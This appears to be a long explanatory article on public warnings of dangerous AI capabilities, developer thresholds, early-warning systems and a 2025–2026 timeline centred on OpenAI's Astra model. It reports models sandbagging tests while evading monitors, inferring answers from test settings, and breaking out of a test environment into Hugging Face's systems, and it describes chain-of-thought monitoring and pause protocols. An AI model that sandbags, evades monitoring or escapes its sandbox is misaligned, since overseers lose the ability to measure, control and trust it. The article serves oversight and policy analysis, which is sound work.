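# Public warnings of dangerous AI capabilities, and the institutions needed to act on them

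## What a capability warning is, and how an alarm differs from a response

A capability warning is a public announcement by an AI developer that one of its models is approaching, or may have reached, a level of ability that the developer considers dangerous. OpenAI issued one on June 18, 2025, in a blog post titled *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company wrote that it expected its upcoming models to reach the level it calls "High" in biology.

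"High" here means that a model could give meaningful help to novices, people with only basic relevant training, who want to create biological or chemical threats. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the same day in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that models were not yet inventing wholly unknown agents. He was worried about people copying threats that experts already understand well. OpenAI added that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one, and admitted that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about the path to a weapon. It went ahead because it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

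Most of the post concerns OpenAI's own precautions. The company trains its models to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones, such as questions about virology experiments, without step-by-step detail. Automated monitors block answers that look unsafe and pass some cases to human reviewers, after which OpenAI may suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. Outside specialists try to break these defenses. Few know both biology and how to attack a model, so OpenAI pairs experts in one with experts in the other. Other controls protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief could use to run a copy of it. OpenAI also promised to hold back any "High" model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks.

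The company gave no date. Heidecke told Axios only that he expected "some of the successors" of o3, then OpenAI's reasoning model, to reach the level. He said that safeguards that worked 99% of the time, or even failed only once in 100,000 times, would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed something like "near perfection". The blog post contains no figures showing how far OpenAI was from that standard.

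OpenAI's requests to others were much looser. It invited a select group of government researchers and non-governmental organizations to a biodefense summit in July, and said it was working on fuller access for vetted institutions. Beyond those groups, it called for the public and private sectors to work together on defenses beyond AI models. These could include stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders, better early detection of new pathogens, infrastructure hardened against biological threats, and investment in biosecurity. It did not name an agency that should do any of this or set a deadline. A year later, in June 2026, top executives of OpenAI and four other AI companies wrote to the US Congress asking for mandatory rules on synthetic DNA and RNA orders, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Industry Leaders Urge US Congress to Regulate Synthetic DNA Amid Biosecurity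 Risks* (2026), so the law probably did not yet require such checks.

### Thresholds, frameworks and safeguards

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them, including OpenAI, have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities would worry the developer and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023.

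The main part of such a framework is the capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, or unauthorized action by it. OpenAI has two thresholds in each field it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model, and security controls while developing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

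Developers mostly define these thresholds in words, and they set them at different levels. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology covers a model that gives someone with a basic relevant technical background real help with a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. Microsoft, in the passages that METR reproduces, also uses "High" for help to someone of medium skill with a known threat, but moves to "Critical" once a model significantly lowers the barriers for someone of low skill. It is not obvious where a person with a basic technical background would fall on Microsoft's scale. Two companies could therefore issue identically worded warnings that mean somewhat different things, and a health agency that received both would have to check each company's definitions to find out.

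Some developers have no capability threshold to warn about. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, and conditions for halting development in eight. Lawmakers have begun to fill the gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Setting these thresholds is separate from telling the public that a model is approaching one.

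Capability warnings vary in how strongly they are worded. In June 2025, OpenAI "expected" to reach a threshold. That December, it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" in cyberattack. In August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that a model named Astra had reached "Critical". The first is a forecast, the second a planning assumption, and the third an admission that the tests no longer support a denial. All three count as capability warnings because OpenAI issued them before it had settled whether a model had crossed the threshold.

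### Incident reports, system cards and essays

An incident report describes harm, or a failure of safeguards, that has already happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, named both an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and "separately" the preliminary evidence about Astra, which was a warning. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but Astra was not among them. Investigators of a break-in can examine logs and question the victim, whereas anyone examining a warning usually depends on the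 developer for both the tests and the judgment of them.

The difference also shows in how such news is classified. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that sorts press reports about AI into "incidents" and "hazards". OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), the entry for the December 2025 warning, is labelled a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. Software assigned that label and it is not an official OECD view, but the distinction is sound, because a reporting system that accepted only events with victims would exclude capability warnings.

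When developers release a model, they also publish a safety document, usually called a system card, that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they applied. It may contain the same findings as a warning, but by the time it appears, customers can already use the model. Axios noted that Anthropic, another frontier developer, announced extra precautions against biological and nuclear misuse when it released Claude 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI models, argues that developers should share the precursors of high-impact capabilities as soon as they identify them, before any release.

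A warning also differs from the finding that may follow it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra reached "Critical," having previously said that it might. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of, so it depends on whether that event is the developer's declaration that the threshold has been crossed or the model's release. A software maintainer with flaws to repair will care mainly about the time until release.

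Executives' essays are further from being capability warnings. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, in a post reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The post built on a November 22 essay in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress. Such texts may well influence policy, but they are arguments about what the industry should do. They contain no claim that a particular model is near a particular threshold, so no test result could confirm or refute them. The June 2025 statement is closer to these essays than OpenAI's later statements are, because it referred to "upcoming" models without naming any.

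### The four parts of an early-warning system

People who deal with floods and cyclones have long thought about what makes a warning useful. UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gives the definition that the UN General Assembly adopted in February 2017. It describes an integrated system that lets people, governments and businesses "take timely action to reduce disaster risks in advance of hazardous events". The system may have four related elements, and the UN has since built a program on them that aims to cover everyone on Earth by the end of 2027. *Early Warnings for All*, from the World Meteorological Organization, lists a lead body for each element. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) applied the phrase "early warning system" to advanced AI, but that field has no comparable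 division of labor.

| Part | Lead body for natural hazards | Counterpart for dangerous AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction | Studies of how a model could help someone do harm, and of who is exposed |
| Monitoring and forecasting | World Meteorological Organization | Tests during training, and a judgment about the next models |
| Communication | International Telecommunication Union | Notice that reaches those who can act, from a source they can trust |
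| Preparedness to respond | International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies | Plans, staff and money outside the developer, in place before the notice comes |

A developer's announcement supplies the forecast. OpenAI runs capability tests while a model is still in training, and it used what it had learned to make the forecast in its June 2025 statement. The post contains no test scores, so the public received the forecast without the results behind it. By contrast, WMO describes weather observations that countries exchange freely and feed into shared forecasting centers, so one country's forecast need not rely only on its own instruments.

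The announcement supplies some of the third part. UNDRR asks for warnings from "an official source" that are authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable, with information on likelihood and impact. OpenAI's statement was public and came before the event, and readers could tell from the definition of "High" what kind of impact to expect. Its only indication of likelihood was the word "expect". OpenAI is also not an official source in the way a national weather service is, because no government gave it the task and it sells the product it was warning about. The statement also gave readers little to act on. A DNA supplier who read it would have learned that the risk was rising, but not which orders to examine more closely or from what month. Some of this vagueness was deliberate, because OpenAI held back details that might help someone get around its safeguards, a concern that storm forecasters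 don't have.

The first part, knowledge of the risk, comes mostly from work done before the announcement. OpenAI consulted specialists in biosecurity and bioterrorism to work out how an attacker might use a model, and worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the role of AI in laboratories. But a developer is poorly placed to know how vulnerable society is, including which suppliers skip their checks or how soon a hospital would notice an unusual infection. Disaster agencies struggle with this too. According to WMO, only 56% of countries report using data on hazard, exposure and vulnerability in their forecasts.

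An announcement contributes least to the fourth part, preparedness. OpenAI's safeguards are a form of preparedness, but they cover only OpenAI's models, and the company conceded in the same post that other organizations might not take the same care. Outside the developer, the work falls to defenders, meaning the software maintainers, health agencies and infrastructure operators who can reduce the harm. According to an article in the defense-policy magazine War on the Rocks, government and industry have no established mechanisms for sharing information about biological risks, while those for cyberattacks are more developed. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that no one in the US government was clearly responsible for responding to particular AI-powered threats, and worried that defenders would not have enough time to prepare. The World Internet Conference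 looked at 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Countries that can't yet process reports of past incidents probably also lack an office to receive warnings of future harm.

A warning system needs all four parts because, according to UNDRR, failure in one component or poor coordination between them can bring down the whole system. Many countries fall short of this UN standard, and only 38% of WMO's members report legal arrangements for warning systems that cover several hazards. Unlike a weather service, which cannot stop a cyclone, the body that issues a capability warning is usually the first able to respond to it. OpenAI, for example, can postpone a release. Such a body also has money at stake. Anews reported that after OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models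 in September 2026, the company cited the competitive cost as a reason for common rules.

A response, as used here, is action that someone takes because of a warning and that lowers the chance or size of harm. Precautions that would have been taken without the warning don't count. OpenAI had already put early versions of its biology safeguards on o3 and other models below the "High" threshold, and its own framework would have required sufficient safeguards before the release of a "High" model even if it had told nobody. The July summit might have led to a response but was not one itself. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), researchers have built increasingly sophisticated tools for finding dangerous capabilities, but much less that would get a finding to the right defenders in time for them to use it.

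Any capability warning raises two questions. The first is whether it requires the developer or anyone else to behave differently. The second is which reporting channels, independent checks, legal powers and prepared defenders must already be in place for anyone to act on it in time.

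## How a developer judges that a threshold is near

Before running the tests that could lead to a capability warning, a developer describes how a model could contribute to a disaster. Security specialists call this description a threat model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it can measure the ability and identify a plausible way it could lead to harm on that scale. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

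Three fields met these conditions in 2025: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Nuclear weapons did not, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI still researches nuclear risk but has no threshold for it.

Threat models are based on limited evidence. In its November 2025 report on the Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind said it builds its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgment. It called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little history to check them against. The estimates are good enough for ranking scenarios, but perhaps not for much else.

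### Writing the threshold

The developer then writes down the ability that would make the scenario realistic. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in cyberattack if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about), from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI repeated both conditions when it warned about Astra in August 2026.

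This wording leaves a good deal to judgment. OpenAI does not specify how many "many" is or how well defended a system must be to count as hardened. It has also paraphrased its "High" threshold for cyberattack loosely, and a model could plausibly meet only one of the two versions. Under the 2025 framework, a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. In its December 2025 warning, OpenAI described "High" as the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

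Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level, or CCL. According to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), Google was testing whether a model could give significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google was therefore measuring how much an attacker saves, whereas OpenAI's "Critical" threshold concerns what a model can do without human guidance. A model that made a skilled criminal ten times as productive could reach Google's level and still fall short of OpenAI's.

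Anthropic's labels have referred to protections. In May 2025, it applied AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4, a set of safeguards that includes defenses against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals on a wide range of subjects. According to Newman and colleagues, Anthropic did this although it had decided that its worrying test results did not amount to major new risks. A move to a higher level therefore showed that Anthropic had added precautions, and readers had to look in the system card to learn what the model could do.

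Thresholds also change over time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, has a second kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level. According to a newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a CCL. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework too, though the company still used the same two "Critical" conditions when it released Astra in September. A new definition can put an unchanged model over a threshold, so anyone comparing warnings from different years needs to know which version of the framework each one relied on.

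### Testing and deciding

The least demanding tests compare a new model with an older one the developer already considers safe to release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says these comparisons use mostly automated question sets and take days. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, for example, the developer may not need to test further.

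If a model does better, developers test it for the skills needed at the steps where experts think most would-be attackers fail, such as practical laboratory work in biology. These tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The most realistic method is to simulate an attack. A developer might ask two groups of novices to carry out a safe sequence of laboratory steps, let only one group use the model, and compare how often each group succeeds. These trials are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum doubts developers can run them on every model.

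OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. For each test, it sets a score in advance, called an "indicative threshold". Reaching that score suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company set the score for one biology test. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, altering any that came from publications. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which someone makes a mistake and the experiment fails. Twelve other experts then took the test. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of that group. Astra scored 48%, which exceeded the threshold even though it got more than half of the questions wrong, because the questions are hard for specialists too.

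OpenAI has less evidence for judging "Critical" ability in biology. It introduced three tests in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, and surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide what scores should cause concern. It admitted that choosing these scores was difficult, called them preliminary and expects to change them.

People make the final judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's staff send the test results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, attacks on the model by experts, or tests by outsiders. Members consider how much they trust each test, so a high score alone does not determine their decision. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject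 the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. This arrangement gives technical staff some distance from the release schedule, but the leaders who make the final decision also run the business.

The timing of the tests limits how early a warning can come. OpenAI's framework ties most testing to a planned release, although the company can test an earlier version of a model if it forecasts a severe risk during development. A half-trained model may fail a test that the finished model will pass, and the Forum considers current methods for predicting the finished model's results from earlier ones unreliable. Some developers therefore track signals that take less work to measure during training, such as how well the model predicts the next word in scientific texts, and investigate when progress departs from the usual pattern.

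OpenAI has since described more regular checkpoints. In November 2026, it said a model must pass one safety review before employees use it outside isolated research systems and another before public release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The first review could give OpenAI reason to issue a warning some time before release.

### Alert thresholds

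An alert threshold is a test score that a developer sets below a capability threshold, to get warning that a model is approaching it. Google DeepMind (2024) announced such a system in May 2024, called "early warning evaluations". It promised to run the evaluations often enough to get warning before a model reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which Google released in March 2025, set off one of these alerts. As Newman and colleagues recount, Google wrote in the model card that the model's performance in cyberattack tests had "passed our early warning alert threshold". Google thought revisions over the next few months might reach the CCL, though it had not found that this model did. It had accelerated its work on safeguards and begun putting a response plan in place. The alert was useful to Google because it came with a rough timeframe and a plan. Outsiders learned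 of it from the documentation of a model that people could already try. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

Google has since moved some of this early notice into the framework through the Tracked Capability Levels. Unlike an alert score, these levels describe a risk that already deserves its own safeguards, even if the model never reaches the CCL above it. Google also published a separate safety-framework report for Gemini 3 Pro.

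As designed, OpenAI's indicative thresholds give less advance notice, because a model that passes one may already have reached the capability threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers who are behind the most advanced companies, and it includes a requirement to publish two scores. The lower score is an alert, and the developer is confident that a model scoring below it lacks the dangerous ability. The higher score is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. If a model scores between the two, the developer cannot yet say whether it has crossed the threshold.

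### Showing an ability and failing to rule it out

To show that a model can do something, a developer needs to see the model do it. Showing that it can't is harder, because a failed attempt might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

METR's template describes how a developer can rule out a dangerous ability. The developer looks for a task so basic to the ability that a model unable to do it very probably lacks the ability too. The developer then tries hard to get the model through the task, for example by retraining it to attempt harmful work, connecting it to useful software, or setting several copies to work together. If the model still fails, the developer has strong evidence of safety. Success shows only that one prerequisite is in place, and the developer can no longer use that task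 to rule the ability out.

A developer may conclude that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold because the model is close to it, or because the tests are too easy or too unreliable to tell. Readers of OpenAI's August 7 statement about Astra could not tell how much each had contributed, because the company referred to "significant advancements" but published no scores. In either case, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it falls short of the threshold.

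The positive finding also required judgment. OpenAI based its September 1 finding about Astra partly on working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The first condition calls for many systems, so OpenAI had to decide that these examples, together with the other tests, were enough. METR's template requires a developer to act before anyone makes that decision. Unless the developer has reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, it must put the safeguards in place, or stop development and deployment until it can.

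### What weakens the tests

OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to assess "High" ability in cyberattack because they had become saturated, meaning that recent models score so well that the results no longer separate them. It is also considering retiring the laboratory troubleshooting test. A saturated test can still show that a model is no longer weak, but not how far the model is from the next threshold.

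High scores can also come from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models attack known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw by its catalogue number, and exploited that one instead. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, so memory probably accounted for only part of the first result. The new test will have the same problem once descriptions of those flaws enter the training data of later models.

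Tests understate a model's abilities when elicitation, the effort to draw out everything it can do, is incomplete. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on them whatever it knows, so developers also test versions trained not to refuse. These versions do not always score higher. On one protein test, OpenAI's version of Astra without refusals scored 0.35, while the ordinary version scored 0.40. Scores also depend on the tools and setup a model is given. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of software vulnerabilities. Outsiders keep finding such improvements after a model's release, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave a margin for them or give each result an expiry date.

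The most awkward possibility is sandbagging, in which a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. When OpenAI pushed Astra to do this, the model could underperform without its monitors noticing. In most of these experiments, OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that it can sandbag, not that it does so unprompted. Models can also pick up clues that testers didn't mean to give. In another protein test, OpenAI did not tell models that exactly one of five candidates was correct, but some intermediate versions inferred it from a setting whose name included "single_true".

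Astra and the version without refusals both scored 0% on that test, while Astra's predecessor scored 7.6%. A faulty test, a weak model or a model holding back could each produce such a score, so the Forum advises that unexpectedly low results may deserve investigation. For early warning, a score that is too low is more worrying than one inflated by memory, because it can mean that no alarm is raised, whereas an inflated score may cause a false alarm.

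### How much notice an alert gives

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the notice can disappear. Suppose that an ability doubles every T months, and that the developer places its alert at a fraction a of the capability threshold. After t months, a model that started at the alert has reached a × 2^(t/T) of the threshold. Setting this equal to 1 gives the time between the two:

t = T × log2(1/a)

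If the alert is at half the threshold, a = 1/2 and the gap is one doubling, or T months. The developer will not use all of it. A model may pass the alert just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, and the results then take time to analyze. In the worst case, therefore:

notice = T × log2(1/a) − interval between tests − time for analysis

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in February 2026 that ability in cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. If a developer sets an alert at half the threshold, tests every three months and takes a month to analyze the results, it has at worst 4.7 − 3 − 1 = 0.7 months, or about three weeks, before the model reaches the threshold. If ability doubles every three months instead, the developer could finish its analysis a month after the model has crossed the threshold.

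| Doubling time | Interval between tests | Notice at worst | Notice at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 3 months | 0.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | −2.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | −1 month | 2 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |

All four rows assume an alert at half the threshold and a month of analysis. In the best case, a test falls just as the model passes the alert. With a three-month doubling time and quarterly tests, the analysis will finish after the model has crossed the threshold one time in three, if the model is equally likely to pass the alert at any point between two tests.

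METR's template allows at most six months between full evaluations. It also requires one whenever a model uses at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last model evaluated. At the current pace of progress, the second rule would have to trigger most evaluations. A month for analysis is also reasonable, since OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to its finding that Astra met the threshold.

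A developer can get more notice by testing more often or by setting the alert lower. To guarantee three months' notice with quarterly tests and a month of analysis, it would have to set the alert at about 36% of the threshold if ability doubles every 4.7 months, and at about 20% if it doubles every three. A lower alert also produces more alarms about models that are still well short of the threshold.

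The formula assumes smooth growth, but models improve in jumps. If a new model is more than twice as capable as its predecessor, a single training run could go from below an alert set at half the threshold to above the threshold itself, and only tests during the run would catch the model in between. The formula also needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Many tests lack such a scale. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests measures the correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory results, which cannot exceed 1, and has an indicative threshold of 0.6.

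No one knows exactly where a threshold written in words falls on a numerical scale, so the fraction a is also an estimate. Poor elicitation can understate a model's ability enough to use up the margin before the calculation starts. If a 4.3-fold gain from using a team of agents counted fully as ability, a developer that had tested only single agents would underestimate ability by more than two doublings. The calculation also gives the developer's own notice, and the public gets a day less for each day the developer waits to publish.

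The doubling time is uncertain too. Models tested after February 2026 exceeded the 4.7-month trend, so a developer that had planned its cyber tests around that figure would have had less notice than it expected.

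## The warnings issued since 2025 and the time they gave

OpenAI issued three capability warnings between June 2025 and August 2026. Within two months of each warning, it released a model that it treated as having reached the threshold it had warned about. The table gives the dates and also lists two cases in which a developer gave outsiders no notice before the model came out.

| Developer and field | Date of notice | Wording | Threshold declared or treated as reached | Release | Lead time |
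|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | June 18, 2025 | "Expected" upcoming models to reach "High" | July 17, 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | July 17, 2025 | 29 days to both |
| OpenAI, cyberattack | December 10, 2025 | Planning as though each new model could reach "High" | February 5, 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | February 5, 2026 | 57 days to both |
| OpenAI, cyberattack | August 7, 2026 | "Cannot rule out" that the model had reached "Critical" | September 1, 2026 (Astra) | From September 3, 2026 | 25 days to the declaration, 27 to the start of release |
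| Google, cyberattack | After release, in the model card | "Passed our early warning alert threshold" | Google did not find that this model had reached it | March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview) | None before release |
| Anthropic, biological and nuclear misuse | May 22, 2025 | Applied AI Safety Level 3 protections | May 22, 2025, as a precaution (Claude Opus 4) | May 22, 2025 | None |

Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may have published warnings of their own, so these five cases are not a complete count.

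OpenAI's warnings came 27 to 57 days before release, but nobody outside the company could have known that in advance. The two warnings of 2025 named no model and gave no date. A software maintainer who read the December warning could not have told whether release was eight weeks or eight months away.

Firm findings came much later than the warnings. OpenAI released one model in July 2025 and another in February 2026, and each time it announced the same day that it was treating the model as "High". It announced its finding on Astra two days before release. A health agency or software company that waited for a firm finding before spending on defenses would therefore have had at most two days to prepare before release.

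### Biology and cyberattack, 2025

The model that followed the biology warning was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. It did rate "High", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. Twenty-nine days is very little time to train and test a new model, so OpenAI had probably started work on ChatGPT agent well before it published the warning. If so, it could have told readers what kind of product it had in mind.

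The December warning contained more evidence. OpenAI reported scores from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These figures gave outsiders some idea of the pace of improvement, which they had not had in June. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a specialized coding model and GPT-5 is a general one, which may explain some of the gain. Readers also had no way to tell what score would count as "High".

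OpenAI played down the danger in the same announcement. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main concern was the models' growing ability to work for long periods without help, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. He thought such attacks were comparatively easy to stop, and that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". He was only partly right. Seven months later, OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, and the company noticed only after they were inside its data-processing systems.

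OpenAI announced two measures for defenders along with the warning. It planned a Frontier Risk Council, on which experienced security specialists would advise its staff. It was also testing Aardvark, a tool that finds security gaps in software, with developers who had applied for access. Aardvark had found critical flaws before the warning, so it does not count as a response to the warning. The council might count as one if its advice changed what OpenAI did.

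OpenAI first applied the threshold on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as "High" in cyberattack capability. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. The warning came 57 days before GPT-5.3-Codex was released, the longest lead time in the table, though this may reflect OpenAI's release schedule more than any wish to give defenders more time.

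### Notice that came with the model

Anthropic gave no public notice before it put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4. The protections were in place from the day of release, so the lack of notice may have had little effect on misuse of that model. It mattered more to anyone outside Anthropic who needed time to prepare for similar models from companies with weaker safeguards.

Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview also came too late for that model, but it was somewhat useful as a forecast of later ones. A defender who found the passage in the model card would have had a rough timeframe, which OpenAI did not give in either of its 2025 warnings.

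Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company also held back its most capable cyber model, Mythos, from general release between February and June 2026, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog. He thought the delay had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. In June, Anthropic warned about models that improve themselves and called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Axios does not link that warning to a particular model or threshold, so there is no event against which to measure its lead time.

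### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was already changing how it trained and tested models when it warned about Astra. In July 2026, several of its models broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI did not name the other four, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable public model. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026).

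GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a real break-in even though OpenAI had rated it "High" in cyberattack, one level below the company's top threshold, "Critical". The break-in happened while the models were taking a test of cyber ability, without a malicious user.

OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it happened. It had focused its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, mainly internal use of its best models and its largest training runs. It later conceded that the monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI also concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the models its customers used were better protected than the ones its researchers were testing.

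OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, in its research computing clusters. It soon restored a limited and more secure way of running code, then reviewed research jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

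### Astra, from August 6 to September 3

OpenAI tested Astra over several days at the start of August. On the evening of August 6, it concluded from the results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyberattack ability. It announced this less than a day later, on August 7. This is the only one of OpenAI's three warnings for which the company has said when it reached its conclusion.

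OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and encryption of its weights. Wherever Astra acted as an agent, automated monitors would read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and could trigger an interruption of risky activity. OpenAI also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model, and would recommend security controls to outside testers.

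In August, OpenAI accepted some delay to both its research and the release of a model. Axios suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic had already delayed the general release of Mythos, but a developer can postpone a release without slowing its research.

On August 18, eleven days after the warning, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model makes repeated attempts at tasks and earns rewards for success. The warning does not appear to have caused the pause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense, and if the two weeks were already over, it began no later than August 4, two days before the finding about Astra. In September, OpenAI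 said that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and had included some of Astra's training.

Other measures did depend on the finding. From August 7, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, where for other models of similar ability it required this only in reinforcement learning and tests. It also imposed its strictest security on work involving Astra, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move into environments that met the standard. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research first. (Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.)

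OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was checking. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the model seemed to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system would page staff, who had another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work. By comparison, in July OpenAI had taken a week to find out about a break-in by its own models. The first 30-minute limit is a goal and the second is an instruction, and OpenAI did not say how often its staff had met them.

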